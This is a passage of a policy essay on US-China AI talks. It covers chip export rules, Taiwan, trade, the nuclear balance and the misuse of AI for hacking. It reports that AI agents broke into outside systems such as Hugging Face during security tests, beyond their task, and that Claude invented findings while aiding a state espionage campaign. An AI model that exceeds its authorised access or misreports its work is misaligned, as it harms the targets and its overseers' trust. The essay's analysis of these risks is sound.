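The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau thinks chips sent there are too likely to end up with Chinese users. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report their shipments. Another change makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

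The bureau said that companies could use the computing power to train AI for better weapons, "coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption", and disinformation. These reasons matter more for the Xiong'an remark than the technical details do, because they concern malicious uses, with the Chinese state as the main suspect. Washington was trying to prevent misuse by keeping computing power away from Beijing, rather than by working with Beijing as Thornton and Friedman wanted.

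Both policies come from the same people. According to the announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent heads the Treasury and also leads the AI dialogue. One part of the government is therefore unlikely to have been undermining another's diplomacy by accident.

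Domestic politics probably explains some of the rule's timing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned after reports of a relationship with a Chinese national suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the long-awaited rule the latest sign of the affair's influence on policy. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that America's best chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

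The administration has both tightened and eased its chip controls. In January 2026 the bureau eased its policy with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which let Chinese buyers apply for Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but no longer the company's best. Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own.

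Experts disagree about how export controls affect the talks. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA Group, argues that attributing Chinese progress to loopholes and theft makes technical dialogue on safety harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening the controls in exchange for an AI safety pact. Domino Theory reports both views. The Brookings authors want to keep export controls out of the dialogue so that a dispute over chips can't block discussion of cyberattacks.

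The first weeks of the new rule give Bessent some support. Xi met Trump on the day it took effect, and China's public account still favoured human control of AI. But the meeting is a poor test, because China was hosting the summit and Xi could hardly have cancelled over a chip rule. At the next technical exchange, American officials would be asking Chinese specialists to discuss the weaknesses of models that the United States is trying to stop them from training. Whether the specialists attend, and how much they disclose, would be better evidence.

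The controls are also a weak defence against the attackers Friedman described. Training a leading model takes a huge number of chips, but running one takes far fewer. The controls may slow the next Chinese model, but they don't stop criminals from running models they have already downloaded. Mallaby's trade might do more against misuse than the controls if Beijing agreed in return to stop its companies from publishing models with dangerous hacking capabilities. Neither government has publicly proposed such a deal.

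### Whether the visitors had any influence

According to the Xinhua readout, Thornton and Friedman asked for closer cooperation between the two countries against the malicious use of AI. No joint measure against terrorists or criminals who use AI has become public since 23 October.

Some later steps move toward what Thornton and Friedman wanted. The closest is the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described on 10 November, because a test before release can show whether a model is able to break into a power company. But the two governments had already scheduled the exchange in September, and the Brookings authors had recommended sharing technical practices of this kind in July. The incident channel also dates from September. Bessent's military understanding deals with a different danger, and the chip rule treats China as the problem.

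If the meeting had any effect, the most likely one is Trump's talk of "joint guardrails". In September he was reluctant to add any guardrails, but by 19 November he said that he and Xi agreed that some were needed. Friedman also uses the word, but Biden's officials were already using it for the Geneva talks in 2024, and nobody knows what Trump meant by it in Shenzhen.

The order of events would prove little even if the match were closer. The APEC meeting was already scheduled, with AI on its agenda, so anyone who called for cooperation in October was likely to see some announcement in November. Many other people were also giving Trump the same advice. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slowing the development of the most advanced models, and public demands for regulation had been growing since before the September summit.

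No official has publicly credited Thornton or Friedman, and no policy has appeared with a feature specific to their proposals, such as an agreement binding Friedman's seven American and Chinese companies. Either would be better evidence of their influence. If Friedman did influence Washington, it was probably through his columns, which officials could read in English months before he went to Xiong'an.

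## Is AI a greater threat to stability than Taiwan, trade or the military balance?

Thornton and Friedman called the malicious use of AI the biggest risk to "constructive strategic stability". Trump and Xi had adopted that phrase in May without agreeing on what it meant, and how AI ranks among the threats depends on the definition.

### What each side means by stability

In the Cold War sense, stability means that neither country could escape nuclear retaliation by the other. Many Chinese nuclear experts largely accept this Western definition, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), a study of Chinese texts, found that most authors thought China didn't need an arsenal equal to America's as long as both countries stayed vulnerable. On this definition, the worst threats are those that might disarm one side, such as very accurate missiles,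 missile defences or sabotage of the systems that carry a launch order. Tariffs don't matter, and hacking matters only if it gets near nuclear forces.

The Trump administration uses "strategic stability" in a more commercial sense. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the May summit and concluded that Washington was "advertising deals" and Beijing "advertising a doctrine". The White House spoke of stability based on "fairness and reciprocity" and listed aircraft orders, beef, poultry and critical minerals, along with understandings on Iran and North Korea. On this view, the main danger is that the other side will stop honoring its commitments.

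In his May briefing, reproduced in Tracking People's Daily's *The Deal Beijing Offered Trump*, Wang Yi defined the stability Beijing wants as a relationship with cooperation as its mainstay, competition within limits, manageable differences and an expectation of peace. He said that to keep the peace, each country must respect the other's "core interests", a term that for Beijing always includes Taiwan. A commentary in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, made the link explicit by discussing Taiwan under the heading of lasting stability. Chinese scholars extend the idea to supply chains, technology and global governance.

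Misuse of AI could fit a definition that wide, but nobody in Beijing or Washington has put it first. Before the May summit, Su Liuqiang, a scholar in Shanghai, said in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026) that Trump wanted progress on beef, Boeing and beans, while China wanted progress on trade, technology and Taiwan.

Thornton and Friedman therefore used Beijing's phrase but ranked the threats differently. Their claim is strongest if stability means only the absence of dangerous crises between the two countries. William Reinsch gives it a similar meaning in CSIS's *A Summit of Equals*, translating the slogan as "don't rock the boat". Even under that definition, there are other serious contenders for the main threat.

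### Taiwan

Xi told Trump in May that Taiwan was the most important issue between their countries and that handling it badly would lead to "clashes and even conflicts". Froman (2026) noted in *Beyond Taiwan, a 'Decent Peace' at the Trump-Xi Summit* that Xinhua published the warning before Xi had finished speaking. Froman expected the first real test to be a pending sale of American arms to Taiwan worth about $14 billion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump calls $14 billion Taiwan arms deal a 'negotiating chip' with China*, the package includes interceptors and air defence missiles that Taiwan says it needs to deter a Chinese attack.

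Six months later the sale had still not gone through. Bonnie Glaser and Noah Munk report in the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan* that Congress informally cleared the package in January 2026, but the White House never sent the formal notification that has to follow. In August a senior Republican, Michael McCaul, expected Trump to send it soon, according to Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026). On 17 November Wu and Lai (2026) reported in *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* that the package remained stalled, although an earlier one worth $11 billion was going ahead.

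The administration says American forces need the weapons for the war with Iran. A Taiwanese defence expert partly supports this explanation, telling Wu and Lai that manufacturers can't make some of the missiles fast enough. But Trump called the sale "a very good negotiating chip" and said he had discussed it with Xi in detail. In 1982 Ronald Reagan assured Taiwan that the United States had not agreed to consult Beijing about such sales.

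The delay has avoided a quarrel between Trump and Xi, but may only have postponed it. Glaser and Munk argue that Beijing now believes it has a say in the timing of American sales, and that the longer Trump keeps the hold in place, the angrier Beijing will be when he lifts it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December, which gave Trump a reason to keep waiting.

Chinese military pressure on Taiwan has changed in form more than it has eased. Wu and Lai report about 5,400 Chinese military flights towards Taiwan in 2025, and only 2,401 in 2026 up to 12 November. But China now rehearses a blockade in more of its exercises. Its coast guard patrols reached the island's Pacific side in June, and it recently put more than 100 vessels in waters near Taiwan and Japan in an unannounced drill.

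Taiwan is the most obvious way the two countries could end up at war. A commentary in Sinification's *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks* warns that disputes over the Taiwan Strait or the South China Sea could escalate into major fighting, including the use of nuclear weapons.

### Trade, rare earths and chips

A new trade war is much more likely than a war over Taiwan, because the two countries fought one in 2025. Each raised tariffs until they choked off trade, and each threatened to cut off supplies that the other couldn't replace. China's strongest leverage was its control of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the magnets in cars, wind turbines and missiles. The United States could withhold advanced chips and the tools for making them.

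The truce that followed has lasted through short extensions. It was due to expire on 10 November 2026, but the day before, China extended its part to 10 January 2027, according to Reuters' *China Extends US Trade Truce by Two Months* (2026). Beijing kept a 10% tariff on American goods and continued to suspend another 24% and to waive its export controls on some critical minerals. Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, reported for the Global Times that Washington extended its own suspensions, including that of a rule applying American export controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies.

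Much about trade remains unsettled. The two governments have not yet finished the $60 billion package of tariff cuts they proposed after the September summit. American officials complained that month that rare-earth deliveries were falling short, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). American courts have struck down some of Trump's tariffs, and Beijing has warned that it may respond if he replaces them under another law. Washington's November rule on renting chips abroad added another grievance.

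Still, a president can reverse a tariff with a signature, and in 2025 both governments stepped back once each saw the harm the other could do. Henry Huiyao Wang, who runs a Beijing think tank, calls this "mutually assured disruption" in *From Strategic Rivalry to Strategic Stability*. This mutual restraint may not last. Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to the National Committee's collection, says each country is using the truce to reduce its dependence on the other. If the United States finds other sources of rare earths and China learns to make its own advanced chips, each will have less to lose from a confrontation, including one over Taiwan.

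### The nuclear balance

China has more than 600 nuclear warheads, and the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to the Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The Stockholm research institute SIPRI put China's total at 500 in its 2024 yearbook, a figure Beijing disputed, according to China-US Focus. The Pentagon has projected that China will have more than 1,000 by 2030.

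No treaty limits any of this. New START, the last such treaty between Washington and Moscow, expired in February 2026, and China has never accepted limits on its forces. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised to talk about reducing nuclear risks but set no date, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China refuses to negotiate three-way reductions while its arsenal is so much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

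The Chinese build-up might improve stability by the Cold War definition. A force of 1,000 warheads is harder to destroy in a surprise attack than one of 300, so Chinese leaders would feel less pressure to use it early. The danger is that Washington will build more weapons in response, and that Beijing and Moscow will then do the same. This arms race would take years and would be unlikely to start a crisis by itself, but the size and safety of the arsenals would determine how bad a crisis over Taiwan could become.

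### The case for AI

AI changes faster than diplomats can write rules for it, which was already a problem with missiles. In 1970, during the first US-Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons (1969 to 1972), the United States began deploying missiles that each carried several separately aimed warheads, and the resulting agreement did not limit those warheads. But each side could at least count the other's silos by satellite. Software is far harder to count, and anyone who obtains a copy can make more. The official AI talks lapsed for two years after the Geneva meeting, and Mythos appeared before they resumed.

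AI also affects the other disputes. Taiwan matters more because it makes most of the world's advanced chips, and American limits on those chips are a large part of the trade dispute. Both militaries are bringing AI into their planning. Much of this has nothing to do with malicious use, which is a problem for the Xiong'an remark. Beijing, for example, resents the chip controls because they could keep China behind in AI.

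The strongest argument for ranking AI first is that people outside both governments can start a crisis. Only a government can impose a tariff, and an invasion of Taiwan would need Xi's order, but a gang could use an AI model to shut down a hospital without either government's approval. Trump and Xi could therefore keep every promise they had made to each other and still face a crisis. But Taiwan's voters can also upset the peace, because they choose a government that neither Washington nor Beijing controls, and Hsiao expects tensions to rise before the elections in 2028. Individuals can also cause military accidents. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter pilot flew too close to an American surveillance plane and died in the collision, and China held the American crew for eleven days.

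### How AI could worsen a Taiwan crisis

Suppose the Chinese coast guard is rehearsing a blockade when the computers at one of Taiwan's gas terminals stop working. Taiwan imports nearly all its gas and has little room to store it, so a long stoppage would cause power cuts. A criminal gang has broken in with an AI model's help and wants a ransom. Taiwanese and American officials see a blockade exercise and a fuel shortage in the same week, and assume Beijing is behind both. The US Navy prepares to escort tankers. Chinese leaders, who know they didn't attack the terminal, conclude the Americans are using the outage as a pretext.

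AI makes it easier to mistake a criminal gang's cyberattack for a state's. Investigators have often treated skill as a clue, because only a few governments could carry out the most difficult attacks. If a gang can get that skill from a model, a sophisticated attack no longer points to a state. The gang could also have the model copy the habits of a known Chinese group. Defenders can use AI to examine the evidence faster, but this would help only if they finished before politicians acted.

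Speed is a separate danger. CISS's *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua University, notes that AI is entering early-warning systems, command links and combat platforms while the time for decisions shrinks. If one side's software recommends a response in seconds, the other side's commanders have a reason to automate their own response. That leaves people less time to question a warning. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw a satellite warning of five American missiles and reported it as a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. A rushed officer whose software confidently recommends a response might not stop to consider the number of missiles.

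Susan Thornton, a former American diplomat, writes in the National Committee's collection that incidents with unmanned vehicles have become more frequent in the western Pacific, and that AI will make them more likely to escalate. A collision between drones kills nobody, which might keep both governments calm but might also tempt them to take risks they would never take with a pilot.

The gravest danger involves nuclear command, meaning the sensors that detect an attack and the networks through which leaders order a reply. Mutual vulnerability depends on these as much as on warheads. According to CNA, recent Chinese writings already treat some non-nuclear capabilities as able to undermine the other side's deterrent. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment argued in a 2018 article, *Escalation through Entanglement*, that the danger grows because some of the same satellites and communications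 serve both nuclear and conventional forces. During a Taiwan crisis, an American agency might enter a Chinese military network only to find out where ships were going. Chinese officers who discovered the intrusion could fear that the Americans were about to block a launch order. They might disperse their missiles or put them on higher alert, and American satellites would detect the change. AI would add to this fear by making such intrusions quicker and more common. The 2024 agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons wouldn't remove the fear, because human officers could still mistake spying for an attempt to block a launch.

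AI might also calm a crisis. Better analysis of satellite pictures could show that a Chinese fleet was carrying too little fuel and ammunition for an invasion. But hasty decisions and threats to nuclear command come mainly from the two governments' own use of AI. Thornton and Friedman's remark about malicious use covers the gang at the gas terminal, but not an accidental error in a warning system. In May, Froman noticed a similar gap in the proposed AI talks, which seemed to concern keeping models away from "nonstate actors" and to leave out what the Chinese state might do with them.

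### Ranking the risks with invented numbers

If the gang's attack did lead to a war, it would be hard to say whether AI or Taiwan had caused it, because the war would have needed both. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much a ranking of the threats depends on which cause such a war is counted under.

Suppose that in any year there is a 20% chance of an AI-enabled attack that causes a crisis between the two governments, and a 1% chance of a war over Taiwan. Suppose also that, on an arbitrary scale, the crisis does 10 units of harm in the first year and the war does 1,000. Multiplying chance by harm gives an expected harm of 2 units for the AI crisis and 10 for the Taiwan war. The war's expected harm is five times as large, even though the crisis is twenty times as likely.

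Now suppose the harm from an AI-enabled attack doubles every year as the tools improve, while everything else stays the same. The expected harm from AI is then 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 units in successive years, or 62 in total. The expected harm from Taiwan is 10 units a year, or 50 over the five years, which is less than the total from AI.

| Measure | AI-enabled attack | Taiwan war | Bigger risk |
|---|---|---|---|
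| Chance in the first year | 20% | 1% | AI |
| Harm if it happens in the first year | 10 | 1,000 | Taiwan |
| Expected harm in the first year | 2 | 10 | Taiwan |
| Expected harm over five years | 62 | 50 | AI |
| Expected harm in the first year, with half the war risk counted under AI | 7 | 5 | AI |

The last row covers the overlap between Taiwan and AI. If AI-enabled attacks would set off half of the possible wars, 5 of Taiwan's 10 units could equally count as harm from AI. For the attacks to set off that many wars, only one in forty would have to end in war.

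The five-year result is sensitive to the assumed growth rate. If the harm from AI grew by half each year instead of doubling, its total would be about 26 units, and Taiwan would stay well ahead. Friedman often writes about where the technology is going, so he may have been thinking several years ahead. But a diplomat preparing for the next summit would sensibly put Taiwan first.

### What would justify "biggest"

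The most persuasive evidence would be a case in which criminals' or terrorists' use of AI led the two governments to break off talks, move forces or retaliate against each other. No such case has become public. Many damaging attacks without such a response would count against the claim, since they would suggest that Washington and Beijing can tell a crime from an act of war.

War games could provide some evidence before a real crisis occurs. Researchers could give teams of former officials the same Taiwan blockade scenario, add an unexplained cyberattack to half of the games, and compare how often the teams escalate. They could then vary whether the players know that criminals have access to powerful AI. Because players take more risks than presidents, the difference between the groups would be more informative than the total number of games that end in war.

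The claim would also gain support if the danger over Taiwan shrank, for example if Trump sent the $14 billion package to Congress and Beijing only protested. A return of the blockade drills on a larger scale would suggest the danger was growing. For now there is a stronger case that Taiwan is the biggest risk, because a war there would do the most harm and both armed forces are preparing for one. It is easier to argue that AI is the fastest-growing risk than the biggest, but Xinhua's text doesn't attribute that view to the Americans.

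## Is malicious use the main danger from AI?

The warning that Xinhua attributed to Thornton and Friedman covers malicious use of AI by anyone, whether a gang that shuts down a hospital or a spy agency that enters a foreign power grid, but not loss of control of AI.

Washington and Beijing would need a different agreement for each of these dangers.

| Danger | Example | What an agreement would do | Whom it would restrain |
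|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by small groups | Criminals shut down a hospital and demand a ransom | Keep the most dangerous models from them, share warnings, make arrests | AI companies and criminals |
| Use by one government against the other | An American or Chinese agency plants malware in the other's power grid | Put some targets off limits | Both governments' own spies and armed forces |
| Loss of control | An AI agent breaks into computers that nobody told it to attack | Set common tests and require quick reports of accidents | AI developers, including military ones |

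Real cases can be harder to classify. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm locked computers in British hospitals, Chinese universities and Chinese petrol stations. The US government blamed North Korea, whose hackers had used a tool that the US National Security Agency made and that later leaked. The worm spread far beyond any target that North Korea can have cared about.

### What the tests of hacking ability found

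Friedman's columns are mostly about small groups, and AI systems have recently become much better at the kind of attack he fears. The strongest evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built a harder network called Zero Energy.

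Zero Energy took five months to build, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The designers had left a weakness for the model to find in earlier simulations, but they left none in this one because AISI wanted to know whether a model could find its own way into a properly secured network, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

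AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, without human help. The figures below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
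| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, who heads AISI, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold out much longer.

The task was easier because OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, no security staff were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concludes that the result doesn't show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company.

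That is right, but some conditions matter more than others. Safeguards stop an ordinary customer but wouldn't stop someone who had stolen the model. The absence of defenders is probably the biggest gap, since a security team would have had 15 hours to notice a typical run. All twelve successes also came against a single network with the same setup error, so they show that the model is reliable, but not that it can break into many kinds of network.

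Friedman's alarm began with the AI model Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, estimates that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend at turning known software weaknesses into working attacks. The estimate is rough, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months.

Epoch AI was less sure how much better Mythos was at finding flaws. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 262% above its 2025 level, but companies were also spending far more on looking for them, and Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

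In his April column, Friedman quoted Anthropic on the thousands of flaws that Mythos had found. The company has better evidence that Mythos can exploit flaws, and this should worry him more, since a flaw is of little use to an attacker who can't exploit it.

### How realistic the cave is

The best evidence about attackers like Friedman's two men in a cave comes from Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues' *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), a study for the RAND Corporation. In an earlier experiment, RAND had given people eight hours to solve a set of hacking puzzles with the chatbots available in August 2025. Almost nobody, even among those with technical training, solved the harder puzzles. In 2026 the researchers gave the same puzzles to AI agents, with instructions that required no knowledge of hacking. The agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20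 in total.

So the cost and the skill required have both fallen a long way in a year. But the tests were puzzles with no defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues say that useful tests now need active ones. In May, early users of Mythos and a similar OpenAI model still needed skilled people to direct the systems and check the results, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). The Zero Energy runs in November needed no such help.

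A power company is a harder target than an office network, because the attacker also has to reach and understand the machines that control the current. According to Epoch AI, Mythos completed AISI's simulation of an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, when no other model had completed it. Even if an attack succeeds, the outage may be short. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by operating the switches by hand.

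Documented attacks by small groups are less dramatic than Friedman's scenario. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. The attack involved about as few people as Friedman imagines, but its purpose was money and nobody lost power or water.

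In a newer case, the European Commission detected what its spokesman later called an "AI-generated cyber campaign" on 22 October 2026, the day before the meeting in Xiong'an. According to Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026), the attack disrupted payroll, leave requests and other staff services for more than ten days. Four weeks later, there was no known ransom demand, and the Commission had not said who was responsible. The attackers reportedly used Artex, a free hacking program that runs on AI models. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it, so the Commission's attackers may not have been a small group.

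Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that by late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The agency said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The tools were also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now.

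Two people with little money or training can therefore probably break into a company with badly maintained computer systems today, but no public evidence shows that they could black out a city. AI test results are improving so quickly, though, that the absence of such an attack so far is only weak evidence that none will happen in 2027.

### Open-weight models and the American lead

The men in the cave also need access to a capable model. Anthropic could cut off the criminal in 2025 because it ran the model itself, but nobody can cut off the users of an open-weight model. The largest of these models won't run on an ordinary laptop, but the men could use a rented server over a satellite link.

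Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models, so how long American access limits can work depends largely on how far those models trail the American ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found a gap of four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The leading open model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang estimates that America leads in AI overall by six to nine months.

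The gap varies with the task. Britain and the United States jointly tested Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi completed the test on the weakly defended network once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos became the first model to do so. The best American models completed it six or seven times in ten. On a separate test of 41 browser flaws, the leading American models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on about 20, and Kimi on none. Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

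AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of November 2026. If open-weight models stay four to nine months behind, one of them could break into a network like Zero Energy between March and August 2027. This forecast could easily be wrong, since AISI warned that its July figure doesn't predict how fast open models will match the recent jumps. But it gives a rough idea of how long American restrictions could last by themselves.

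Restrictions may also widen the gap. Chinese developers have partly kept up by distillation, training one model on the answers of another. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depended on capabilities extracted from American models. Developers can't distill a model they can't query, so the most restricted models should be the hardest to copy. Theft or illegal resale of access would undo this advantage. The NCSC mentions illegal resellers, alongside cheap open models, as a source of attackers' tools.

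Even a few months' delay is useful if defenders use it to fix flaws, and many do. Major software companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the maintainers of Linux fixed more than a thousand in one month, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). But a hospital with old equipment and no security staff may not install those fixes for years, so it would gain little from a six-month delay.

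Holding the tools back for longer would require Chinese companies to stop publishing the models that are best at hacking. They have strong reasons to refuse. Yang (2026) reported in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that Chinese models grew from a small minority to a majority of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, between February and September. Free models have won the companies customers they could hardly have reached otherwise, including many in developing countries. The House committee goes further and describes open-weight release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent.

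Even a rule covering only models with dangerous hacking skills would be costly, because hacking skill grows out of programming skill, which is much of what customers want. The two governments would have to set a level of hacking ability above which companies would have to keep a model's weights private, and Chinese firms would reach that level later than American ones.

### Use by the two governments

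Governments were among the first to use AI for serious hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, which slowed the attackers.

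Anthropic made the attribution itself and expressed high confidence in it, but published little of the technical evidence that outsiders would need to check it. Beijing routinely rejects such accusations. Still, Anthropic could see what the group did on its own servers, and it had little to gain from admitting that foreign spies had used its product.

Other reports give similar evidence. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that suspected Chinese hackers used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. Booz Allen is a large American defence contractor that wants Washington to spend more on AI for cyber operations, so it has a commercial interest in such warnings. foxphilip notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the International AI Safety Report treated AI-assisted attacks as largely hypothetical in 2025, but its 2026 edition records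 actual ones by state-level attackers.

China makes similar accusations against the United States, though they usually concern hacking in general. Besides the alleged break-in at its national time centre, China accused the National Security Agency of attacking the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games in Harbin, where police named three people as NSA agents in April 2025. No known Chinese report describes American use of AI for espionage in as much detail as Anthropic's report. The United States may still be using AI this way, since an American agency that used an American model would be unlikely to appear in a public report by the company that made it, and might well run the model on its own computers.

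This weakens Friedman's idea of a common enemy. Washington and Beijing can both call a gang of hackers criminals, but if the hackers work for one of the two governments, that government would have to help restrain its own staff. Each government also has a reason to keep its best hacking models, because it expects the other to do so. Zhipu shows how hard it is to separate criminal hacking from state hacking. Its models can equip criminals anywhere, but the House committee devotes an annex to the company and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. The US Commerce Department had already blacklisted Zhipu in January 2025 for aiding China's military modernisation.

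State hacking can also make crime more dangerous. In the RAND tests, one AI model used the progress another model had made against the same target, which saved it time and money. A gang's AI agent might do the same with a foothold that Chinese or American hackers had left in a power company. Investigators of the gang's attack would then find traces of the state's hacking.

The two governments could still cooperate against gangs while spying on each other, just as they have cooperated on other crimes for years. But an agreement that covered only gangs would leave out the attackers with the most money and patience and the best access to AI.

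### The case for putting loss of control first

Six months before Thornton and Friedman arrived in China, three American researchers went there with a different warning, that AI systems could become too capable and independent for people to oversee reliably or correct. Steven Kelly is a former FBI agent who worked on cybersecurity at the White House. Mark Beall was the first head of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's AI centre, and Karson Elmgren studies China at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They reached Shanghai on 22 April 2026 and spoke at Fudan University and at a forum in Beijing.

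In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) described how each of them approached the issue. Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. Elmgren discussed technical ways to supervise systems too complex for people to check unaided, including using other AI systems. Kelly presented a list of warning signs modelled on intelligence agencies' methods for detecting a coming crisis. They argued that neither country could manage the risk alone and that working together would be a strategic choice rather than a concession. They came home convinced there was a basis for structured talks.

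They don't explain in their short account why loss of control should be easier to agree on than misuse, but the reason is fairly clear. A government that promises to give up a hacking tool loses something useful, but no government wants an AI system that ignores its orders. If Chinese engineers found a reliable way to stop an AI agent from exceeding its instructions, Beijing would lose little by telling the Americans, and China would be safer if the Americans used it. The two sides could share Kelly's warning signs on the same basis, without revealing how their models work.

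The subject also suits Beijing's public emphasis on human control. The visitors had chosen misuse, a danger that Wang's reported answer didn't mention.

Loss of control is also no longer only theoretical. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026).

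There are good objections to putting this danger first. Competition can make a government accept a risk it would rather avoid. Suppose officials in Washington think a new military AI system has a small chance of getting out of human control, but that China will deploy a similar one within months. They may deploy theirs anyway, and Beijing may reason the same way. Both governments would prefer that neither deploy such a system, but neither can count on the other to wait. Some methods for controlling AI also make it more useful, because an army or a company can give more work to a system that reliably follows orders. Each side might therefore keep its best methods to itself.

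Yuyuan Tantian's remarks on the two sides' ideas of risk suggest that Chinese officials might also see runaway superintelligence as an American preoccupation if talks began with it. Accidents caused by AI agents would be a better starting point, since they have already happened and companies in both countries are selling such agents.

Deliberate misuse of AI has done more known damage so far than loss of control, so Thornton and Friedman had reason to mention it first. But states are responsible for some of the best-documented misuse, which makes it a poor basis for cooperation between the US and China. The two governments could more easily work together against the small groups Friedman warns about, although those groups have not yet done anything on the scale he fears. Loss of control has caused less harm than misuse by either states or small groups, but a lasting agreement on it looks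 more plausible because an accident would hurt both countries.

A test such as Zero Energy measures both how much a model could help a criminal and how much damage it could do if it acted against its developer's wishes. American and Chinese specialists could compare such tests without their governments first agreeing on which danger is worse. But each side would be showing the other how good its models are at breaking into networks.

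## Can the two governments cooperate without trust?

To compare hacking tests, American and Chinese officials would have to decide how much to believe of what the other side showed them. Many people in Washington think they should believe very little, and their reasons are worth considering.

### The sceptics' case

A promise about software is hard to check. Satellites can count missile silos, but an AI model is a set of files that fits on a few disks, and a data centre training a dangerous model looks the same from above as one recommending videos. If China promised not to build a model that could black out a city, American inspectors could test every model Beijing showed them and still miss one it had hidden, and Chinese inspectors in California would have the same problem.

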